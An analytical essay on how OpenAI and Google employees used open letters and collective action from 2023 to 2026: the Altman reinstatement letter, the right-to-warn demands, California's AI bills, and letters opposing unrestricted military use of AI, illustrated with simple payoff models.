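Some employees also trusted Altman and wanted to keep working for him. Many posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X. Altman had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he still approved every hire, so most of the staff had some personal reason to be grateful to him. But not all of the signers who knew him best trusted him. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and had at times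 deceived her. She still wanted him to remain chief executive.

Her reason was fear that OpenAI, which she described as being at "catastrophic risk", would fall apart. Sutskever gave much the same explanation. In Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), he calls his change of sides a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, and says he felt the company "would be destroyed" without it. He never said he had been wrong about Altman's honesty.

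Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, gave a version of this reason based on AI safety rather than on saving a business. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury she had signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and her doubts about Altman helped their case. But she had little to gain by inventing a reason for having supported him, and her account shows that someone could sign a letter for Altman without much confidence in him.

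The fear was reasonable by Monday. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI's customers were approaching Anthropic and Cohere, two rival AI companies, in case they needed another supplier. Rivals were also trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and Marc Benioff, who ran the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match their pay.

The letter made the danger worse, because a company that might lose most of its staff is a bad place to stay. An employee who would have been content to work under Shear on Sunday night had much less reason to stay once 500 colleagues were threatening to leave. Each signature gave the remaining employees another reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. This is one reason not to count the 747 signatures as 747 independent judgments that the dismissal was a mistake.

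The people who described this fear in court did so more than two years later, and wanting to save the company is a flattering motive. Sutskever testified that he had put his life into OpenAI and did not want anyone to destroy it. That may well be true, but he also had a financial interest in saving the company because he owned a very valuable stake in it.

### The share sale

Other employees had a financial interest too. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. One was in progress when the board dismissed Altman. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December. According to Shontell, the money had not yet arrived, and the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

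The Irish Times cited a Bloomberg report that Thrive, the buyer, was leading investors' efforts to bring Altman back. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary and so a weak source, says that Thrive suspended its investment and signalled that it would go ahead only if he returned. If so, employees could tell how his absence would affect the sale.

Individual employees had large sums at stake. In *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail gives typical base salaries starting at $300,000 and share packages of $2 million over four years, with some people getting much more. Hagey told the podcast network TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" and believed their shares would be worthless if Altman left. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them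 for the shares they would lose.

Current and former employees spoke most frankly about money in anonymous interviews with Business Insider a few weeks later. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that one of them said Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked." A current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies.

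These quotations deserve some weight, because admitting to a bluff or to greed does not make the speaker look good. But nobody can tell how representative they are, and the person who called it a bluff no longer worked at OpenAI. The same interviews suggest that the bluff was mainly the threat to join Microsoft. According to DailyAI, insiders said that employees were ready to leave but hoped to join other AI start-ups. The board would still have lost these employees if they had gone to start-ups instead of Microsoft.

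The desire for money and the fear of collapse are hard to separate as motives, because either would lead someone to sign. If OpenAI fell apart, its staff would lose their shares and the work they cared about. A fair test would compare employees who had many shares to sell with recent hires who had few, but that would require private information about what each person owned.

The board could have reduced the financial motive by dismissing Altman in mid-December, after the sale closed, when many employees would already have had their money. They would still have owned other shares, and the delay would have given Altman more time to find out what the directors were planning. But dismissing him about two weeks before employees expected to be paid gave almost all of them a reason to want the decision reversed quickly. The sale still went ahead, and after Altman's return OpenAI gave employees an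 extra month to decide whether to take part.

### Pressure to sign, and the people who did not

Some of Business Insider's interviewees said they had felt pressure to sign the letter, according to Sohail. The Irish Times reported that Sutskever came under increasing pressure from staff over the weekend to change his position. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, said there was pressure on people to do so.

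The circumstances would have made most employees hesitate to refuse, although the sources do not describe a manager threatening a subordinate and there is no count in them of how many people felt pushed. Many employees could see their superiors' names on the letter. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had also heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". This account is second-hand and comes from an opponent, but if the calls took place, employees were hearing directly from Altman, who might soon be their boss again.

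Aschenbrenner is the best-known person who refused to sign. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected to details of the letter. According to Zvi, he disliked that it did not call for the new board to be independent. The letter did ask for two "lead independent directors", so he may have wanted a wholly independent board, or doubted that the candidates suggested by Altman's supporters would be independent of him. His objection shows that employees could refuse to sign without supporting the old board, as others signed without supporting Altman.

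OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said the company told him it was because he had taken security concerns to the board. It had also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. He said that someone at the company had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". This is only his account, and Zvi noted that OpenAI had not replied to it after more than a week. His account does not establish that OpenAI punished him for refusing to sign, since the dismissal came months later and after other disputes. But his experience would not have reassured an employee in November 2023 who worried that people would remember a missing signature.

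The published lists offer limited evidence about other employees. OpenAI researchers had recently written a paper on using one language model to explain the inner workings of another, and nine of its ten authors still worked at the company. When about 505 people had signed the letter, only two of the nine had done so, including Sutskever. When the list reached 702 names, five had signed, compared with about eight if they had signed at the company-wide rate.

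This could mean that researchers who worked on understanding and controlling AI were more sympathetic to the board. But nine people are a small sample, and somebody picked this paper because its authors' names were missing. Some of the four may have signed later that evening. The three who joined between the two lists may have given in reluctantly, or they may have been asleep when the first list came out.

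At the final count, 23 people had not signed. Most have never publicly explained why. Some may have supported the board, but others may have been ill, on leave or unwilling to sign any public threat.

### One employee's choice

A simplified example shows how the reasons to sign change as the number of signatures rises. A hypothetical engineer at OpenAI has shares that would be worth $2 million at the price in the planned sale, half of which she has not yet earned. Like many of her colleagues, she assumes the shares will be worthless unless Altman returns. She has no strong opinion about whether the board was right.

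Signing affects her finances in three ways. It slightly raises the chance that Altman returns and so that she gets her $2 million. It also protects her from being a conspicuous non-signer if he does return, which could cost her the job and the $1 million in shares that she has not yet earned. Against this, the board might dismiss her for signing if it wins, and she might lose $100,000 in pay before starting work elsewhere. Her expected gain from signing is therefore

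G = d × $2,000,000 + r × q × $1,000,000 − (1 − r) × s × $100,000.

Here d is how much her signature raises the chance that Altman returns, and r is the chance that he returns. q is the chance that she loses her job for not signing if he returns, and s is the chance that she loses it for signing if he does not.

Suppose an OpenAI employee is deciding whether to sign. With 50 signatures, Altman has a 20% chance of returning, and hers would raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. She is one of 720 people who have not signed, so the chance that anyone would later hold that against her is only 0.1%. Signing carries a 5% risk of punishment by the board, which might well make an example of the first 50. With 500 signatures, Altman's chance is 50%. The risk of not signing has risen to 1%, while the risk of signing has fallen to 0.1% because the board can hardly fire 500 people. With 740 signatures,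 Altman's chance is 80%, and one more would raise it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. She is now one of only 30 people who have not signed, so the risk of not signing is 5%, and the risk of signing is practically zero.

| Signatures so far | Gain from making Altman's return likelier | Gain from not standing out | Expected cost of punishment by the board | Overall gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
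| 50 | $2,000 | $200 | $4,000 | −$1,800 |
| 500 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $50 | $6,950 |
| 740 | $200 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,200 |

The probabilities are invented, and different ones would change the totals. The direction of the changes is more reliable, because a larger crowd gives each signer more protection and makes each remaining non-signer easier to notice. At the end, an engineer who thought the board was right would refuse to sign only if keeping her name off the letter was worth more than $40,200 to her.

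The example also shows that the share sale alone does not explain why nearly all employees signed. The engineer has $2 million at stake, but her own signature raises the expected value of her shares by $2,000 at most. If her colleagues get Altman back, she can sell her shares whether or not she helped. This is the same free-riding problem that discourages people from joining a protest. Most employees had a financial reason to want the letter to succeed, but a full explanation also has to consider how little signing required of them and the possible consequences of not signing.

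Signing the letter carried little risk because it committed an employee to so little. She could sign and stay in her job. If she had to leave, Microsoft had promised her a job and Salesforce had offered to match her pay. Leaving would have been much riskier. It emerged in 2024 that OpenAI could exclude former employees from its share sales, so people who left might have been unable to sell even the shares they had already earned.

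Pressure to sign is a poor explanation for the first 500 signatures, because many colleagues had not yet signed either. It could explain more of the 247 or so that came later, but many of those people may simply have woken up, read the letter and agreed with it. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed for each reason, and general models of herding are useful only for deciding what evidence to look for.

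### What the board could still do

The board kept its legal power after Sutskever signed, because the three outsiders were a majority of the four directors who remained after the dismissal. They held out on Monday even after nearly the whole staff had signed. According to The Irish Times, they were prepared to test whether the employees would quit.

The directors had some reason to doubt that the employees would leave, because the threat was loosely worded and the employees disliked Microsoft. But being wrong would have badly damaged the company. If only a third of the 747 signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, probably including many of the researchers who were hardest to replace. The directors could have hired a new chief executive, but that person would have had to rebuild the company while its customers looked for other suppliers.

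Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reports that the remaining directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors, particularly Toner, were much more supportive. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have helped little if the staff had refused to work for the combined company.

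The board's other option was to publish its case against Altman. Sutskever's memo might have changed some minds, and a clear statement on the Friday might have prevented the letter. By Monday it was probably too late, because hundreds of people, including Sutskever, had signed a public letter calling the directors incompetent.

Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, and that Nadella forced the board to act by guaranteeing a job to anyone who wanted to leave. That seems right, but it means the employees owed part of their leverage to Microsoft. Without the guarantee, 770 people would have had to find new jobs individually, and few could have expected to stay with their teams. Because of it, the directors had to consider that most of OpenAI's staff might move to Microsoft together and work under Altman.

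The staff had other powerful allies. Investors were exploring legal action against the board, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Microsoft also had a say in who would replace the directors. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. As with Maven, several kinds of pressure coincided. But at Google a small minority of employees opposed the executives, whereas at OpenAI the employees were on the same side as most of the executives, the investors and the company's most important business partner. Organisers who face a hostile management therefore can't count on the same result from the same percentage of signatures.

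The staff got nearly everything they asked for. Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, one of the two people the letter named, became chairman of the new board.

Campbell told the court that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as their predecessors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company had removed three directors who were focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. He said his worries about OpenAI's culture had begun before the crisis. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Fortune (2024) described this as giving control to Altman and his allies. The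 letter made such decisions easier for Altman, but this one came six months later, and OpenAI might have disbanded the team under another chief executive too.

### A correction or an override

On a favourable reading, the employees corrected a badly handled decision. The directors had dismissed the head of a large and successful company without preparing his staff or its main investor, and apparently without a convincing public explanation ready. They chose an interim chief executive who turned against them within days, and then replaced her with someone from outside. The employees knew far more than the three outside directors about what it took to keep OpenAI running. They saw that the company was about to break up and used the only power they had to stop it. On this view, Campbell was right to sign, because a weakened nonprofit board was still better for safety than no nonprofit board.

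The opposing view is that employees with millions of dollars at stake overrode the body that was meant to restrain the company. McCauley testified that OpenAI's founders had structured it "to resist pressure from investors", but the structure did not protect the board from employees who owned shares and wanted the same thing as the investors. David Schizer, a law professor, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's side paid him to testify, but the point is hardly controversial. A board has little power over its chief executive if it can dismiss him only with the agreement of people whose wealth depends on him.

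Both readings contain a good deal of truth. There is strong evidence, from the board's own side as well as its opponents, that the board handled the dismissal badly. The evidence that it was wrong about Altman is much weaker. Murati and Sutskever had seen more of the relevant facts than almost any other signer, and both still criticised his honesty when they later testified under oath. They signed because they feared what would happen without him. Most of the others had not seen the memo, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether its accusations were true.

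That makes the letter a poor model for using a quorum to guard against one person's mistake. Agreement among many people corrects individual errors when each of them has looked at the evidence, but most of the signers complained that they had not been given any. Nearly everyone also had the same financial reason to prefer one answer, and adding more signers does not cancel out a bias they all share. A further question for the unilateralist argument is whether such a unanimous staff should count as many actors or as one.

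In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Campbell had signed the letter partly to keep OpenAI's safety work out of Microsoft's hands. By the time of the verdict she had already resigned, after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team.

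## The 2024 call for a right to warn and former employees' appeals in 2025

Just over six months after 747 OpenAI employees threatened to quit, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about the technology. Six of them withheld their names. Over the following year, small groups of current and former staff also backed a bill in California, asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, and urged two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from restructuring. These groups were too small to threaten a company by resigning together, and many of their members had already left, so they had little of the leverage that brought Altman back and, like a lone whistleblower, depended on being believed.

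### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging the agreement breached it, according to her report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, traces the agreements back to at least 2017 and says the equity was often worth millions of dollars. The threat to equity seems to be more recent. Zvi quotes Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, and had no equity to lose. Schlatter said the threat applied only to post-2019 employees.

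Some people had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, understood from his paperwork and correspondence with OpenAI that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity, and he told the company he considered the policy unethical.

Altman responded to the Vox story by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. But he had reportedly signed some of the documents containing it, which makes his claim not to have known harder to accept, though he may have signed them without reading them.

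On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release people from existing clauses, except mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees.

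The release was incomplete. In some of the emails, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Schlatter's email released him from the ban on criticism, but he was still forbidden to reveal that the ban had existed, so he had to ask permission to say he was free of it. OpenAI also kept its power over share sales. In at least two sales, it had let former employees sell up to $2 million in shares each, compared with $10 million for current staff.

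All of this happened before the 13 published their letter. OpenAI changed its exit terms because of a journalist, leaked documents and a few individuals who refused to sign or were willing to talk. As with Project Maven, lone dissent came first, and the joint action built on it.

### Thirteen signers and four commitments

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees: five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. Time gave the same totals, while The Decoder also listed Anthropic among the signers' companies, presumably because Nanda had once worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua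 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- **No gagging agreements.** A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity a person had already earned. OpenAI's old exit terms would have broken this commitment.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The process had to be "verifiably anonymous", so employees would not have to take the company's word that it could not identify them.
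- **Open criticism.** Employees could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- **Protection for disclosure as a last resort.** A company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees would have to try it first. Until then, they would remain free to go to the public.

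The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, one of the former OpenAI employees, gave the example of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities in its models. If OpenAI gave the responsible team too little time for these assessments, it would be breaking a promise to the public, but an employee who noticed could report it only to OpenAI.

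OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. It had set up an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new Safety and Security Committee, on which Altman sat, but neither was the independent channel the signers wanted.

The last commitment drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, supported some form of whistleblower protection but said this one would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". This is close to the unilateralist objection, because although thirteen people had agreed on the request, any one employee could use the protection without anyone else's agreement. Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues had asked for her opinion on launches, even though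 they knew it might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

The letter required employees to use an adequate channel first, so "carte blanche" overstates what it asked for. How much this requirement would help depends on what employees do when their concern is rejected. In the earlier example, twenty employees each had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful leak, which made the chance of at least one leak 64%. Suppose they must first consult an independent body, which correctly advises against the leak. Nobody leaks if everyone accepts the advice, but if half of those who wanted to leak decide that the process has failed and leak anyway, each person's chance of leaking is 2.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is still about 40%. The signers did not specify who would decide that a process had failed. Zvi supported the other three commitments but thought this one went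 too far. He preferred to leave extreme cases to people who would break the rules and accept the consequences.

### A warning with few details

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers offered little evidence. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied the allegation. Platformer found a 165-page paper about the dangers of advanced AI more informative. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had already dismissed, published it on the same day.

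The signers had answered this complaint in the letter, writing that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI's concessions in May had not removed this obstacle. A former employee released from a non-disparagement clause could call the company reckless, but could not publish an internal test result that might prove it. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, listed confidentiality agreements among the biggest obstacles to criticism. She said AI companies can also discourage criticism informally, such as by becoming less willing to collaborate on research.

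The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. People with damning evidence and people with only a general unease could have signed the same letter. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers, so confidentiality can't explain his lack of detail. He signed because he thought employees should have a protected way to report a serious problem if they ever found one. That is a good reason to ask for a reporting channel, but it also means the number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous any company's work was.

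### Support for California's SB 1047

The Markup (2024) reported that Google staff had called for this sort of protection in 2021, after the company dismissed the leaders of its Ethical AI team. Since 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has let workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it does not cover warnings about dangerous technology.

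California legislators took up the new letter quickly. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on advanced AI, opens by quoting the letter at length. The bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models, adopt reasonable safeguards, and undergo outside audits. It would also have protected employees who spoke up about those risks.

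On 9 September 2024, after the bill had passed both houses, current and former employees of AI companies published a statement asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They argued that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number of signatories at around 120, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. The signatories included Hinton, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems.

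According to a San Francisco Standard count cited by Tech.co, 37 of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Publicly contradicting their employers took more courage than supporting a bill their managers liked, but because they were asking for a law, they did not need to reveal anything confidential.

Later that month, Newsom vetoed the bill the employees had supported. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but thought the bill was not well grounded in evidence about how AI systems behave. OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and the US Chamber of Commerce had also opposed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, and their work contributed to a successor bill, SB 53, according to the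 committee.

### Former employees against the restructuring

OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business became public in the autumn of 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares in it and run charitable projects.

On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing the plan, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Most had worked on AI safety or policy. They argued that the company was betraying the mission that had attracted them. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements. Markov by then worked for Anthropic,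 a competitor, so OpenAI could easily accuse him of bias, but he also said that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won.

The judge refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. This was awkward for the former employees, because their knowledge of the facts was the main thing they could offer a court.

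They did better with regulators. On 23 April, more than 30 people published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring. The letter lists ten former OpenAI employees among its signatories, including the first, Page Hedley. The Associated Press report in Newsday also gives ten, but Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine. Law professors and three Nobel laureates signed too.

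The argument was mostly legal. OpenAI's founding documents committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty against a nonprofit. If control passed to an ordinary board, the attorneys general would lose this power, while shareholders could sue if the directors neglected profits. The signers also argued that no sale price could make up for the loss of control. They compared the plan to a nonprofit dedicated to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

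Almost all of the former employees' evidence in 2025 was already public, including Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that the nonprofit structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. They could make a detailed case without breaking any confidentiality agreement, which the 13 signers of the 2024 letter had been unable to do.

OpenAI soon announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out its terms. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the new company's directors. Those directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. California signed its own agreement with OpenAI,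 the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he would not oppose the deal in court.

The former employees had won their main demand, but Delaware's published conditions do not include the cap on investors' profits that they had also wanted to keep. It is hard to say how much they contributed, but they probably strengthened a case that regulators were already making. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter, and she credits her own and Bonta's pressure for OpenAI's change of plan. A separate coalition of California nonprofits and labour groups was also lobbying Bonta.

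### What a small group adds to one whistleblower

Several people who describe the same thing are harder to dismiss as mistaken or resentful than one person. But the number of signatures overstates the corroboration, because some people signed more than one document. Together, the 2024 letter, the court brief and the letter to the attorneys general have 27 named signatures from 18 former OpenAI employees. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed all three. Many of the 18 had also done similar jobs, so they may have shared assumptions as well as information.

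Employees who act as a group can share some of the risk. Four current OpenAI employees could sign the 2024 letter anonymously because five former colleagues gave their names, which made the letter more credible than four anonymous complaints would have been. Legal risk is harder to share, because anyone who had signed the old exit agreement was personally liable for breaking it, however many others spoke up. Still, a company that sued a dozen former employees at once would attract a lot of attention.

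Asking for a procedure also makes agreement easier. Nanda and Kokotajlo had different opinions of their former employers, but both could support an anonymous reporting channel. If the signers had been wrong about the danger, their letter would have done little damage, because it disclosed no secrets and the companies could refuse its requests.

### Protections by late 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It gives employees some of what the 2024 letter asked for, and OpenAI's policy changes give them another part.

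| Request in the 2024 letter | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's announced changes |
|---|---|---|
| No gagging agreements | Bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to managers | Dropped the clause from standard exit paperwork; mutual clauses remain |
| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts | Requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel; reports reach directors | Anonymous hotline |
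| Open criticism in public | No specific protection | Released most former staff from the ban on criticism |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | None | None |

California's SB 53 (2025) protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team might not qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the danger need not come from illegal conduct, which partly closes the gap that the 2024 signers described.

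SB 53 also helps employees indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a safety promise of the kind Hilton described can therefore now be illegal in California, and the state's ordinary whistleblower law may protect an employee outside the safety team who reports it. Other states have begun to regulate advanced AI. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws cited recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies.

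Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not passed by the end of that year. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives confidential test results to a journalist, even if she has tried the internal channel first.

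## Letters against unrestricted military use of AI at Google and OpenAI, 2026

In late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse the US military unrestricted use of their AI models. The next day, OpenAI agreed to a contract for classified military work. Google signed its own two months later, a day after hundreds of its employees had asked it not to. OpenAI tightened its terms after an outcry. Google kept its contract, although its employees were asking for much the same thing that their predecessors had won over Project Maven in 2018.

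### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer of advanced AI to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its Pentagon contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused these terms on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

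He gave a different reason for each limit. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the surveillance that worried him. He thought current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle.

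The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Officials mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). They also worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied.

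Accounts differ on who wanted to change the terms. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a reprinted Washington Post report, says Anthropic sought to add a clause. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) describes the limits as already part of the contract, and Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* says Anthropic was happy to continue under its existing terms. Amodei's statement fits the Fortune and Zvi accounts better.

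The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said the government had never done to an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the government was calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it. On 27 February the Trump administration applied the label. Anthropic went to court, but its rivals had now seen what could happen to a company that refused.

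### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The joint letter, titled "We Will Not Be Divided", was collecting signatures by 26 February. The signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to continue refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. The request was narrower than the one Google's staff had made over Maven, because a company could grant it and still do plenty of military work.

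The organisers, who worked for neither company, said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They verified that signers were employees but let them hide their names from the public, and about half did. As outsiders, the organisers could run a letter across two rival companies without risking their own jobs, though readers had to trust that they had verified the signers properly.

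Anonymity also made it harder to pressure colleagues into signing. In November 2023 an OpenAI employee could see which colleagues had not signed the letter supporting Altman, but a half-anonymous list does not show who is missing. But an anonymous signature is a weak commitment, because the signer can later go along with the employer without anyone noticing.

The number of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on Thursday evening. Lee (2026), writing for Business Insider, gave 176 and 47 on Friday, and Engadget later reported a total of over 450. By Saturday there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a reposted article. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees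 sign open letter* eventually put the total at nearly 1,000. About 330 of them must have signed after OpenAI made its deal.

The signers were a small share of each company's staff. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, so its 573 signers were about 0.3%. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its share was roughly 1% or more, compared with 97% for the letter that brought Altman back. Separately, more than 100 Google employees asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for similar limits on Gemini, Google's main AI model. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

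### A game between two companies

The signers accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They argued that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. In a simple model of this reasoning, Google and OpenAI each decide whether to refuse the Pentagon's terms or give way. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

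| | OpenAI refuses | OpenAI gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Google refuses** | Google 4, OpenAI 4 | Google 0, OpenAI 3 |
| **Google gives way** | Google 3, OpenAI 0 | Google 2, OpenAI 2 |

Both companies do best if both refuse, because the Pentagon then has to accept limits to get the models it wants. A company that refuses alone does worst, because it loses the work and may be punished as Anthropic was, while the Pentagon gets an unrestricted model from its rival. A company that agrees alone wins all the work but drops a limit it would have preferred to keep.

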